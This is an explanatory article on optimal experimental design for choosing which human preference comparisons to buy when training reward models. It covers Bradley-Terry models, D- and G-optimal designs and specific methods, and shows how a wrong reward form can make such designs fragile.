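# How fragile are optimally designed human feedback budgets when the preference model is wrong?

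## What is an optimal feedback design, and what does it assume?

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that studies which measurements to make when each one costs money. It grew out of agricultural trials in the early twentieth century, took much of its mathematical form around 1960, and is now used in areas from clinical trials to nuclear physics. In the last few years, researchers have applied it to the human judgements that AI developers buy to train language models. An optimal feedback design is a plan for spending the budget for these judgements, which specifies which of the possible questions to ask human judges and how often to ask each one.

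Such a plan needs a mathematical model of the judges. In their survey *Optimal experimental design*, Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) write that every problem of this kind involves an experiment and a statistical model that predicts what candidate experiments would yield. The planner must choose the model before there are any data, and "optimal" always means optimal for that model.

### From comparisons to a reward model

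After its first round of training, a language model can continue text but may not answer questions well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the main methods for improving its answers. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt in a set of 33,000. The team used these rankings to fit a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Finally, GPT-3 produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made GPT-3 more likely to give high-scoring answers. Contractors preferred the answers of a tuned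 model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

In that last step, the reward model scores each answer in place of the human judges, so the language model is also trained towards the reward model's errors.

The unit of feedback is the comparison, in which a judge decides which of two answers to the same prompt is better. A contractor who ranks four answers supplies six comparisons, and one who ranks nine supplies 36. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the 2026 price of one piece of human preference data at about $1 or more, sometimes over $10 per prompt, against less than a cent for a label from an AI judge. Lambert's example of a small contract with a data vendor is about $500,000. At one to ten dollars a label, that buys between 50,000 and 500,000 comparisons, a tiny fraction of the pairs of answers a language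 model could generate, so the developer has to choose which pairs to have judged.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rest on an assumption that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the log odds that a judge prefers answer A to answer B equal the difference of the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of winning, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them.

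The classical form of the model gives every item its own free score, which suits chess players, or a public leaderboard where a limited number of AI systems meet repeatedly. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain that this falls short for reward modelling because comparisons are far too sparse and the reward model has to score answers that no judge has seen. The remedy is to make the score a function of the answer's features. If φ(A) is a list of d numbers describing answer A, the simplest choice is a weighted sum, r(A) = θᵀφ(A), where θ is a list of d unknown weights. Real reward models have a similar final step. According to Lambert, they usually add a small linear layer that turns a language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into one score.

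With a linear reward, the probability that A wins depends only on θᵀz, where z = φ(A) − φ(B) is the feature difference. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, point out that this is ordinary logistic regression, with feature differences as the inputs and the judge's choices as the yes-or-no outcomes. Fitting it means finding the weights θ that make the observed choices most probable. About sixty years of design theory therefore apply. They state that their derivation treats the features as known and the reward as exactly linear in them.

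### The information in one comparison

Statisticians measure how much an observation narrows down unknown parameters by its Fisher information. For one comparison under the linear Bradley-Terry model, the Fisher information is the matrix

p(1 − p) zzᵀ

where p is the probability that the first answer wins. The information from independent comparisons adds up, and with many labels the inverse of the total is approximately the covariance matrix of the estimated weights. More information therefore means tighter estimates.

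The matrix zzᵀ holds all the products of the entries of z. A comparison gives information about the weights only along the direction in which the two answers differ, so two answers that match on a feature give no direct information about that feature's weight. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the judge's yes-or-no label. It is 0.25 at even odds, 0.09 when one answer wins 90% of the time, and about 0.01 when it wins 99% of the time. For the same z, a comparison at 99% therefore gives roughly a twenty-fifth as much information as one at even odds. Shen and colleagues compare this to a world chess champion playing a beginner, where we learn little from the result about how good either player is.

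When one of these factors is large, the other tends to be small, because answers that lie far apart in features have a large z but also tend to have p far from 0.5. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives the rule of thumb that items near p = 0.5 are the most informative. That is right when z is fixed, but not exactly right when the planner can also choose z. With a single feature of weight θ, the information z²p(1 − p) peaks where θz is about 2.4, which means the judge picks the better answer about 92% of the time.

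The best gap is 2.4/θ, but θ is what the developer is collecting feedback to estimate. Huan and colleagues note that linear regression with constant noise avoids this circularity because its Fisher information does not depend on the parameters. For comparisons, Shen and colleagues work around it by using p from the current reward model. A design that is best only at such a guessed value is called a locally optimal design.

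### Designs and two ways to rank them

The candidate pool is the set of all comparisons a developer could buy. A design assigns each candidate a share of the budget, where the shares are nonnegative and sum to one. If the budget is n labels, a candidate with share w gets about nw of them. A design can therefore spread the budget evenly across the pool or spend it all on three comparisons, each labeled thousands of times, presumably by different judges.

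We start with linear regression, where the algebra is simpler because every label has the same noise variance σ². The average information in a design is M = Σ wᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ, and the covariance matrix of the estimated weights is (σ²/n)M⁻¹. One matrix is seldom better than another in every respect, so the planner needs a single number to rank designs by, and two choices of that number matter most here.

- A D-optimal design makes the determinant of M as large as possible. As Huan and colleagues explain, this gives the confidence region for the weights, an ellipsoid in d dimensions, the smallest possible volume.
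- A G-optimal design is about predictions. At a candidate z, the fitted model's prediction has variance σ²/n times v(z) = zᵀM⁻¹z. A G-optimal design makes the largest v(z) in the pool as small as possible.

Neither choice requires the planner to know how noisy the labels are. *Optimal Experimental Design for the Polynomial Maximization Method* (2026) makes the general point that multiplying M by a constant leaves the optimal design unchanged. But the noise must be the same for every candidate or vary in a way the planner knows.

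Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that estimating weights and predicting scores lead to the same optimal designs for linear models. A design is D-optimal exactly when it is G-optimal, and exactly when its largest scaled prediction variance v equals d, the number of parameters.

The proof, in outline, starts with the average of v over the candidates, weighted by their budget shares. This average is d for every design, so the largest v is at least d. Moving a tiny fraction of the budget to a candidate z changes the log determinant at the rate v(z) − d. If the design is D-optimal, no such move can increase the determinant, so v(z) is at most d for every candidate and the largest v is exactly d. Conversely, if v(z) is at most d for every candidate, no small move increases the determinant, and because the log determinant is concave, the design is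 D-optimal.

To check that a design is optimal, one therefore only needs to compute v across the pool and see whether it ever exceeds d, rather than compare the design with every rival (*The Statistical Compass*, 2026). Work on preference learning has also adopted the theorem with little change. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) uses it to analyse preference data, and Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extended it from single feature vectors to lists of answers that a judge ranks at once.

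Kiefer and Wolfowitz's result is about budget shares, and the two kinds of optimal design can differ a little once the shares must become whole numbers of labels. In the Bradley-Terry model, each zzᵀ is also multiplied by its own factor p(1 − p), so the equivalence holds for a prediction variance weighted by that same factor, at the guessed θ. Mukherjee and colleagues leave p out of their design, so they don't need to guess θ, but their design doesn't account for which comparisons are lopsided.

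An example from Mukherjee and colleagues shows what a design can gain over spreading the labels evenly. Suppose only one of the L questions in the pool carries information about a certain feature. An even spread gives that question only n/L labels on average. Their error bound is proportional to dL/n for the even spread, up to logarithmic factors, and to d²/n for the optimal design, however large the pool. The same theorem guarantees an optimal design that uses at most d(d + 1)/2 of the questions. With ten features that is 55 questions, even if the pool has a million. The design is efficient because it concentrates the labels on these few questions and leaves most of the pool unlabelled.

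### The smallest case: a straight line

The standard first example uses ratings instead of comparisons, since comparisons have no intercept to estimate. Suppose a judge gives each answer a numerical score, and the average score is a + bx, where x is a single feature, such as rescaled length, that runs from −1 to 1. The two unknowns are a and b, so d = 2. The developer can buy n ratings at any values of x, and each rating has noise variance σ².

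One option is to spread the ratings evenly over the whole interval. Another is to put half of them at x = −1 and half at x = 1, with nothing in between. Multiply the variances in this table by σ²/n to get the real ones:

| | Half at each end | Even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Determinant of M | 1 | 1/3 |
| Prediction variance at x | 1 + x² | 1 + 3x² |
| Average over the interval | 4/3 | 2 |
| Largest value | 2 | 4 |

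The largest variance of the two-ended design is 2, the number of parameters, so by the theorem the design is both D- and G-optimal. Because of leverage, points far apart give a more precise estimate of the slope than points close together, and the two-ended design's slope variance is a third of the even spread's. The even spread would need 50% more ratings to match the two-ended design's average variance and twice as many to match its largest variance. The two designs have the same variance at x = 0, and the two-ended design has lower variance everywhere else.

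All of this assumes that the true relationship is a straight line. If it bends in the middle, we can't detect the bend with the two-ended design because it has no ratings there.

### What the assumptions leave out

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true response. For example, a straight line is misspecified for a curve, whatever its slope. The model error is the difference between the true response and the best approximation the assumed model can give.

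Model error matters for design because it can bias predictions, and D- and G-optimality concern only variance. The expected squared error of a prediction is its variance plus the square of its bias. Variance is the scatter that would appear if the developer repeated the whole exercise with fresh labels, and it shrinks as labels accumulate. Bias is systematic error, and more labels of the same kind do not remove the bias that comes from a wrong model. Ignoring bias is fine when the model is right, because the linear case then has none and the logistic case has only a little, which fades with more labels.

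In the straight-line example with σ = 1, the two-ended design's worst prediction variance is 0.02 with 100 ratings. A systematic error of 0.1 at that point would add 0.01 to the squared error, half as much as the variance. With 10,000 ratings, the variance falls to 0.0002, but the bias still adds 0.01, fifty times as much as the variance. A wrong model therefore matters more, relative to variance, for a developer with a large budget than for one with a small budget. Cheap labels don't solve this problem. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but low in bias, and AI-generated preference data the reverse. If that is right, a developer who replaces human judges with AI ones at under a cent a label reduces the variance but may add bias.

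The preference model behind a feedback design can be wrong in four ways:

1. The reward may have the wrong form, for instance if judges like longer answers up to a point and then stop liking them, while the reward model is linear in length.
2. The guessed parameters may be off, so that comparisons the planner expected to be close turn out lopsided, or the other way round.
3. People may not choose as Bradley and Terry assumed: Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that under the model, if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A must beat C by more than either of those margins, and Lambert warns that measured preferences may not even be transitive.
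4. The judges may be biased, giving labels that systematically favour flattery, length or a certain formatting over what the developer wanted them to assess.

The second of these is the mildest. If everything else in the model holds and the design covers every direction in feature space, a bad guess wastes labels but the estimates still converge on the right weights. The other three can leave an error that remains no matter how many labels are collected.

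## How are optimal designs used to choose comparisons for language models?

Most applications of optimal design to language-model feedback follow the same cycle. The developer turns each answer into a list of numbers and, for every candidate comparison, subtracts one answer's list from the other's. The developer then uses these differences to find the comparisons that would help estimate the reward weights most precisely, buys labels for them and fits the reward model. The methods differ mainly in how often they repeat this cycle and in which mistakes they try to avoid.

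### Dope, step by step

Mukherjee and colleagues named their method Dope, short for D-optimal preference elicitation. In one of their tests, the candidate pool came from 2,000 prompts in a public Anthropic dataset, each with two answers. For that pool, Dope works like this:

1. An embedding model turns every prompt and every answer into 768 numbers, and a random projection shortens each list to six. Multiplying each prompt number by each answer number gives 36 features, so the score can depend on how well an answer fits its prompt.
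2. For each prompt, subtract one answer's features from the other's to get the feature difference z.
3. Find the D-optimal budget shares, which make the determinant of the information matrix M as large as possible.
4. Draw n comparisons at random in proportion to the shares and ask a judge to label each one. The same comparison can come up many times.
5. Find the weights that make the labels most probable under the Bradley-Terry model, and rank the answers to every prompt by their scores.

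Finding the shares is a convex problem, which standard software solves reliably. Mukherjee and colleagues solved it in about 5 seconds for 100 prompts and 50 seconds for 800. For larger pools they suggest the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. It starts from a rough design, such as an even split of the budget, and computes the scaled prediction variance v(z) of every candidate. It then moves some of the budget to the candidate with the largest v, and repeats until the largest v is close to d, the number of weights.

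For example, suppose a pool has 100 comparisons and the reward has two features, length and accuracy. In 99 of the comparisons the answers differ by one unit of length, and in the last one they differ by one unit of accuracy. Under an even spread, v is about 1 for each length comparison and 100 for the accuracy comparison. The algorithm therefore moves budget to the accuracy comparison until it has half of the labels, at which point v is 2 for every comparison. If the model is right, this is sensible, because one pair of answers is enough to learn how much judges value accuracy. But if judges like one of those two answers for its tone, the developer has used half the budget to measure a preference for tone that the model attributes to accuracy.

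Dope leaves out the label variance p(1 − p), so a developer can plan the whole budget before buying any labels. Mukherjee and colleagues justify the omission by assuming that every feature vector and the weight vector have length at most 1. Two scores can then differ by at most 2, so no answer wins more than 88% of the time and p(1 − p) stays between 0.105 and 0.25. Under that assumption, ignoring the variance can't do much harm. But the assumption rules out comparisons that almost everyone would decide the same way, such as a correct answer against gibberish.

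On the Anthropic prompts, Dope needed 300 labels to order the answers as well as the closest rival methods did with 1,000. However, these labels were simulated. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the 36-feature model to the dataset's real labels and then drew new labels from the fitted model, so the assumed model was exactly right. The threefold reduction in labels is therefore an estimate of the design's benefit when the model has no error.

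### Updating the design as labels arrive

Shen and colleagues keep the factor p(1 − p) and choose new comparisons after every batch of labels. Their reward model is a small neural network that takes a language model's embeddings as input, so there is no fixed list of features. They use the outputs of the network's last hidden layer as features and, when choosing comparisons, treat only the final linear layer as unknown.

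In each round of their main experiments, they drew 500 prompts with ten answers each, giving 22,500 possible comparisons between answers to the same prompt. They kept a random 20,000 of these as the candidate pool, selected a batch of 125 to 1,000 from it, obtained the labels and retrained the whole network. Retraining changes the features as well as the weights, so the next round starts from different feature differences.

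Finding the best batch exactly would require searching too many subsets. Shen and colleagues instead start as if the entire pool were labeled and calculate how much the determinant would fall if they slightly reduced one candidate's weight. They keep the candidates with the largest effect. For a D-optimal design, that effect is proportional to p(1 − p)zᵀM⁻¹z, which is v(z) times the label variance. The calculation is fast enough to choose comparisons while a user waits. But it scores each candidate separately, so two nearly identical comparisons get similar scores and can both be selected.

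Shen and colleagues do not prove a guarantee for the method. In their experiments, which used existing reward models in place of human judges, it ordered answers better than six other selection rules, and small batches worked better than large ones. They conjecture that the last layer works well because the embeddings are already close to features in which the reward is linear. They also say that the method depends on informative embeddings.

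### Choosing the judge as well

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let the design choose who answers each question. They give every judge a reliability β for each topic, and the probability that the judge prefers A becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βθᵀz))

A judge with β = 0 picks either answer with equal probability, and a judge with a very large β almost always picks the answer with the higher score. Each label contributes the information β²p(1 − p)zzᵀ. At each step, the algorithm chooses the comparison and judge that together most increase the determinant of the information matrix at the current estimate of θ, then refits θ after the label arrives.

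Liu and colleagues prove that the most reliable judge is not always the most informative one. If two answers differ by one point, a judge with β = 2.4 provides β²p(1 − p) = 0.44 units of information, while a judge with β = 5 provides only 0.17, because that judge's choice is nearly certain in advance. The less reliable judge's mistakes help show how large the gap is. This works only if the mistakes follow the assumed curve and the developer knows β.

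They tested the method on PRISM, a dataset in which people from many backgrounds rated chatbot answers from 1 to 100. They fitted each reward model to 5,000 comparisons and used it to choose among two to four answers to each prompt. With batches of 50, the chosen answers had an average human score of 69.7 under dual selection and 68.7 under random selection. When the algorithm chose the comparisons but judges were assigned at random, the average was 68.4, slightly below random selection. The gain from dual selection with real people's labels is much smaller than the gain Dope achieved with simulated judges.

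The evidence is mixed on whether a design should use an estimate of p. Mukherjee and colleagues used Dope for the first 100 of 500 labels, estimated θ from them, and based the design for the remaining 400 on that estimate. The largest prediction error was 100, compared with 16 when Dope was used throughout and 9 for a design based on the true θ. The ordering was less affected, with about 14% of pairs in the wrong order instead of 11%. Liu and colleagues found that using an estimate helped in a simulation with 1,000 labels and randomly assigned judges. The average distance from the true weights was 1.48 when the design used the current estimate of p and 1.84 when it left p out.

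The set-ups probably explain the difference. Mukherjee and colleagues estimated 36 weights and made their guess once, while Liu and colleagues estimated five and updated their guess after every label. A wrong first guess seems to matter most when there are many weights and the developer commits to the guess early. Liu and colleagues also gave their algorithm wrong reliabilities, with errors of up to 3 on values that ran from 0 to 2, and its performance stayed stable. Those errors changed which comparisons and judges the algorithm selected. Such changes can waste labels but do not by themselves bias the fitted reward.

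### What the methods guarantee

Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) prove the sharpest result for a budget that the developer plans in advance in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their method, ODPO, uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm to find what share of the labels each comparison should get, then buys all the labels and fits the reward once. They argue that waiting for each label before choosing the next comparison is impractical with human judges.

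Scheid and colleagues measure error by simple regret, which is the true reward lost by choosing the answer with the highest fitted reward instead of the best available answer, on the prompt where that loss is largest. ODPO's regret is at most of order d/√n, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

Both results require at least d² labels, where d is the number of features. Liu and colleagues used the 3,072 features of the language model Gemma 7B, for which d² is about 9.4 million. Scheid and colleagues put the usual size of a preference dataset at 1,000 to 100,000 labels, so the results cover about 300 features at most. A developer can reduce the number of features by compressing the embeddings, as Mukherjee and colleagues did, but compression discards information that the true reward may depend on, which makes the preference model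 more likely to be wrong.

The constants are also large. With 36 features and a million labels, the upper bound on expected regret is about 3.9, although two scores in this setting can differ by at most 2. The theorem shows how regret scales with the budget, but it doesn't give a developer a usable figure for a particular budget.

Several related methods have similar guarantees. Das and colleagues' Active Preference Optimization (APO) repeatedly requests the comparison whose score gap has the widest confidence interval under the current fit. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that its proof covers a version that estimates p, while its experiments leave p out. Kveton and colleagues (2025) adapted D-optimal design to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They bound the error in the estimated log odds. Schlaginhaufen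 and colleagues combine D-optimal design with randomised exploration. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, describe the guarantees in this literature as worst-case bounds, typically of order d/√n, that do not improve when a particular problem is easy.

The guarantees in this table all assume a reward that is linear in known features, and judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model or its version with reliabilities:

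| Method | Guarantee | Further assumptions | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dope | Largest squared prediction error of order d²/n | Features and weights of length at most 1 | 300 labels do the work of the closest rivals' 1,000, with simulated judges |
| Last-layer Fisher selection | None | Informative embeddings | Better ordering than six other rules, with reward models as judges |
| ODPO | Regret of order d/√n, the best possible rate | As for Dope, and at least d² labels | None; the result is theoretical |
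| Dual selection | Smallest confidence region as n grows; regret of order 1/√n | Known reliability of every judge | Average human score of 69.7, against 68.7 for random selection |

The guarantee for dual selection holds in the limit of many labels, but the PRISM experiment had 5,000 labels for 3,072 weights, fewer than two per weight.

### The objection about near ties

Zhao and Jun argue that D- and G-optimality are the wrong goals for preference learning. A developer who wants the reward model to order every pair correctly only needs to know which score in each pair is higher. Suppose the confidence interval for the score gap is 1 to 5 for one pair and −0.2 to 0.3 for another. A rule that selects the widest interval would assign the next label to the first pair, although its order is already settled. The second pair is a near tie, and its order is still unknown.

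Zhao and Jun's greedy rule scores each comparison by half the width of its interval minus the size of its estimated gap, then requests a label for the comparison with the highest score. The comparison with the wide interval scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the one with the narrow interval scores 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.2, so the rule chooses the second, which is nearly tied.

They show how many labels this can save with an example in which each of d comparisons isolates a different feature. All the true weights are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. The standard error of an estimated weight shrinks with the square root of its number of labels, so settling the sign of a weight θ takes about 1/θ² labels. The last comparison, a near tie, therefore needs about 1/ε² labels, while each of the others needs only a few.

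A G-optimal rule is designed to keep all the uncertainties equal, so it spreads the labels almost evenly. When the near tie has the 1/ε² labels it needs, every other comparison has about as many, and the total is of order d/ε². The greedy rule stops labeling each easy comparison once its sign is clear, so its total is only of order d + 1/ε². With d = 100 features and ε = 0.1, the G-optimal rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

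How much this matters depends on what the reward model is for. Putting two answers in the wrong order when their scores differ by 0.1 loses at most 0.1 of reward, so near ties hardly affect the regret that Scheid and colleagues measure. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should do more than find the best answer, since a model that picks the best of three answers can still confuse the other two. A developer who only uses the reward model to select the best answer from a batch would gain little from the extra labels on near ties.

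Zhao and Jun also propose a more elaborate algorithm. They prove that the main term in the number of labels it needs is close to the minimum for any method, as long as no comparison is too lopsided. The confidence intervals in the proof are valid only if the choice of comparisons did not depend on earlier labels, so after its main phase the algorithm collects new labels for all the same comparisons. The greedy rule skips this step. Zhao and Jun report that both algorithms need fewer labels than existing methods on real and synthetic preference data.

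Their analysis assumes that some weight vector reproduces the judges' probabilities exactly and that no pair is exactly tied. If the first assumption fails, focusing on near ties can backfire, because these are the pairs whose order a small model error can most easily reverse. Suppose the true gap between two answers is 0.05, but the model's best fit is 0.1 too low for this pair. As labels accumulate, the estimate settles at −0.05 and its interval eventually excludes zero on the wrong side. The rule then stops collecting labels for this pair and leaves the answers in the wrong order with high confidence.

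### Where the proofs need the right model

The proof for Dope bounds the prediction error by a product of two factors. The first is the largest value of zᵀM⁻¹z/n over the pool, which equals d/n for the optimal design. This holds however the judges behave, because it involves only the features. The second is the distance between the fitted and true weights, and bounding it requires the preference model to be correct.

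The step is easiest to see when judges give ratings. Let X be the matrix of features of the rated answers, and let the ratings be y = Xθ + η, where θ is the vector of true weights and η is noise that averages to zero. The error in the least-squares weights is then (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀη, which shrinks as ratings accumulate. If the true reward also has a part f that isn't a linear function of the features, then y = Xθ + f + η, and the error gains a second term, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀf. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions across answers doesn't change this term.

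With comparisons, the corresponding step of the proof uses the slope of the log-likelihood at the true weights. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, that slope averages to zero for each comparison, which implies that the fitted weights are close to the true ones. If no weights reproduce the judges' probabilities, no choice of weights makes the slope average to zero for each comparison separately.

When the model is wrong, the fit still converges, but to the weights that best match the comparisons the developer had labeled. The bound no longer limits the distance to the true reward, and a different design would generally lead to different weights. With 36 features, an optimal design needs at most 666 different comparisons. In the Anthropic pool of 2,000, that can leave more than 1,300 comparisons unlabeled, and their scores depend entirely on the assumed form of the reward.

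ODPO's upper bound comes from the same kind of product and fails in the same way. The lower bound still holds, because it describes the hardest case among judges who follow the model, and allowing other judges can't make the hardest case easier. So when the model is wrong, no method can guarantee a regret below order d/√n, and ODPO's regret may be far higher.

Under the theorem for dual selection, the estimates scatter around the true weights within the smallest possible confidence region. If the model is wrong, they scatter around some other point, and the usual formula for the region's size is generally wrong too. This also undermines a safeguard that Liu and colleagues use in the final choice of answers. They rate a policy for choosing answers by the lowest reward it could have under any weights in the confidence region, which protects against answers that look good only because the judges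 saw few like them. The protection depends on the true weights lying inside the region. As labels accumulate, the region shrinks around the wrong point and the safety margin falls towards zero, while the bias stays the same size. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that features that cannot express people's real preferences may systematically bias the reward and worsen the resulting policy.

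## Why do optimal designs fail when the reward has the wrong form?

A D-optimal design concentrates labels where they reduce variance most, which often means on a few extreme candidates. If the reward isn't linear, those labels can be a poor guide to the candidates in between. Box and Draper (1959) analysed this problem in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, starting from the premise that a fitted model is always somewhat wrong. They pointed out that a planner who minimises variance alone will spread the measurements over the widest region where experiments are possible, even if the planner doubts that a straight line holds that far.

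### A straight line fitted to a curve

The judge from the earlier example rates answers by length, x, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Suppose the true average score is a straight line plus bx², where b now measures how much the score bends with length. If b is negative, the judge likes mid-length answers more than a straight line between the two extremes would predict. The developer doesn't know about the bend and fits a straight line by least squares.

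The extra term bx² equals b at both x = −1 and x = 1, so with half the ratings at each end, the fitted line has the right slope but an intercept that is b too high. Its error at x is b(1 − x²), which is zero at the ends, where all the ratings are, and b at x = 0.

With an even spread, x² averages 1/3, so the fitted line is only b/3 too high. Its error is b(1/3 − x²), or b/3 in the middle and −2b/3 at the ends. This line has the smallest average squared error of any straight line over the interval.

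The average squared bias is (8/15)b² for the two-ended design and (4/45)b² for the even spread, a factor of six. The two-ended design still has the lower variance, so the comparison depends on both terms:

- Two-ended design: average squared error = (4/3)σ²/n + (8/15)b²
- Even spread: average squared error = 2σ²/n + (4/45)b²

The two are equal when nb²/σ² is 1.5, and above that value the even spread is better. If σ = 1, the even spread wins once b exceeds 0.12 with 100 ratings, or 0.012 with 10,000. This table shows the average squared error for a fixed bend of b = 0.1:

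| Ratings | Two-ended design | Even spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0187 | 0.0209 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.0067 | 0.0029 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.0055 | 0.0011 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.0053 | 0.0009 | 5.9 |

Going from 100 ratings to 100,000 divides the even spread's error by 23 but the two-ended design's error by only 3.5. Extra ratings never increase the two-ended design's error, but they make it worse relative to the even spread, because its only advantage is lower variance, and variance shrinks for both designs as ratings are added. A larger budget therefore makes the optimal design more fragile, in the sense that the bend needed to overturn its advantage shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

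### How far apart should the ratings be?

Box and Draper treated the spread of the measurements as something to optimise. Let q be the average of x² over the ratings, which is 1 for the two-ended design and 1/3 for the even spread. For any symmetric design, a formula that Wiens (2015), in *Robustness of Design*, derives for this example gives an average squared error of

(1 + 1/(3q))σ²/n + ((q − 1/3)² + 4/45)b²

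Increasing q always reduces the first term, but the second term is smallest at q = 1/3. The two-ended design is the best symmetric design on the interval only if nb²/σ² is at most 0.25. With σ = 1 and 10,000 ratings, b must be at most 0.005.

The table below gives the best spread, measured as √q, that Box and Draper calculated for three mixtures of variance and bias. The last two columns compare the even spread and the two-ended design with that best design, using the formula.

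| Errors under the best design | Best spread | Even spread's error | Two-ended design's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance four times the bias | 0.72 | 1.12 times the best | 1.5 times the best |
| Variance equal to the bias | 0.62 | 1.02 times the best | 3.3 times the best |
| Bias only | 0.58 | Equal to the best | 6 times the best |

In the middle row, where variance and bias contribute equally, the best design is almost the same as the one that minimises bias alone. Box and Draper called this "somewhat remarkable". They suggested that a planner who must ignore one kind of error might do better to ignore sampling variation, whereas design theory until then had mostly ignored bias.

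The finding depends on how large the bias is. Box and Draper assumed that experimenters typically choose a model complex enough to keep its bias no larger than its variance, though they admitted that the idea of a typical case was imprecise. A developer who fits a few dozen weights to 100,000 labels probably has more bias than that, which strengthens their case. But the PRISM experiment had fewer than two labels per weight, so variance may well dominate, and if so a design that ignores it would be a mistake.

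The best design also depends on the shape of the error. For a quadratic bend, only q matters, so placing half the ratings at x = −0.58 and half at x = 0.58 does as well as spreading them evenly. Moving the ratings inward is then enough, without filling the interval, but this works only if the bend is quadratic. Box and Draper proved more generally that if the planner fits a polynomial of degree d₁ and the truth has degree d₂, the average squared bias is smallest when the averages of x, x², x³ and so on, up to the power d₁ + d₂, match those of a uniform distribution. For a line fitted to a cubic, the first four averages must match, and the two inner points do not match the fourth.

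A planner who knows nothing about the true degree has to match all of them, which leads to the even spread. Box and Draper doubted that this much ignorance is realistic. Real responses are usually smooth, so the low powers matter most. Box and Draper therefore concluded that the even spread is not necessarily best, even when bias dominates.

With several features, how much extreme ratings increase bias depends on the shape of the region. Suppose there are k features, each with the same bend b. If the developer places ratings at every corner of a cube, the same algebra gives an average squared bias 5k + 1 times that of an even spread, or 51 times with ten features. If the features instead lie in a ball and the ratings are spread symmetrically over its surface, the factor is 2 + 4/k, or 2.4 with ten features. Box and Draper also noted that these designs add no extra bias to the fitted plane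 when bends in different directions cancel exactly. The factor of six is therefore specific to one feature, and the factor with many features could be much larger or smaller.

### What changes when judges compare answers

In all these examples the extra bias is in the intercept, so the fitted line has the correct slope but the wrong height. A reward model trained on comparisons has no intercept. Box and Draper left the version of the problem where only changes in the response matter as future work.

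Suppose a judge compares an answer at x = 1 with one at x = −1. Both scores contain the same extra term b, which cancels, so the comparison gives the right slope. Comparing randomly chosen answers also gives the right slope on average. Both designs then lead to the same error in the predicted gap between a mid-length answer and a long one. In this quadratic example, extreme comparisons are the better choice at every budget because they have lower variance.

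The problem returns if the error affects the slope. Suppose the true score is linear plus cx³, so that judges react more strongly to a change in length near the extremes than in the middle. To keep the algebra simple, suppose also that the judge reports the size of the score gap, with noise variance σ², instead of choosing a winner. If every comparison is between x = 1 and x = −1, the fitted slope is too high by c. If both answers are drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, the excess is only 0.6c.

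Over evenly spread pairs, the average squared bias is (16/105)c² for the extreme comparisons and (8/175)c² for the even ones, a ratio of 3.3. Because the extreme comparisons have a sixth of the variance, they remain more accurate until nc²/σ² exceeds about 7.8. With σ = 1, the even comparisons are therefore more accurate when c is above 0.28 with 100 comparisons, or above 0.028 with 10,000. The general lesson also applies to comparisons, but only for errors that don't cancel when one score is subtracted from another.

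### A bend too small to detect

Testing for a bend first and changing the design if one appears is unreliable. Huber (2009), in *On the Non-Optimality of Optimal Procedures*, recounts a 1975 result about fitting a straight line to a response that is only approximately linear. Huber found a range of deviations that are too slight to detect statistically but large enough for the even spread to beat the optimal design.

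The rating example shows how wide this range can be. Estimating b from evenly spread ratings gives a standard error of about 3.35σ/√n. At the crossover, b is 1.22σ/√n, just over a third of that standard error. A standard test at the 5% level would then detect the bend about 6.5% of the time, compared with 5% if there were no bend. Even with the best design for detecting it, which puts half the ratings in the middle and a quarter at each end, the test would detect it only about 9% of the time.

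A test on evenly spread ratings has a 50% chance of detecting the bend only once nb²/σ² reaches about 43. At that point, the two-ended design's average squared error is already four times that of the even spread. Failing to reject the straight line is therefore weak evidence that the optimal design is safe.

If the budget is large enough to estimate a quadratic, the developer can avoid this problem by fitting one. But a quadratic has three coefficients, and ratings at only two values of x can't determine them. Ratings from the even spread can, and Huber counts the chance to check linearity as another advantage of that design.

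Huber also noted that the effect is much less dramatic than the harm outliers do to the standard deviation as an estimate of spread. There, replacing 0.2% of normal observations with ones three times as variable is enough to make a supposedly inferior estimate more efficient than the standard deviation.

### The worst case over many errors

A developer rarely knows whether the missing term is quadratic, cubic or something else. Huber (1975) allowed every model error up to a certain size and judged a design by the worst of them. *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias* (Wiens, 2025) gives a version for a finite pool of N candidates.

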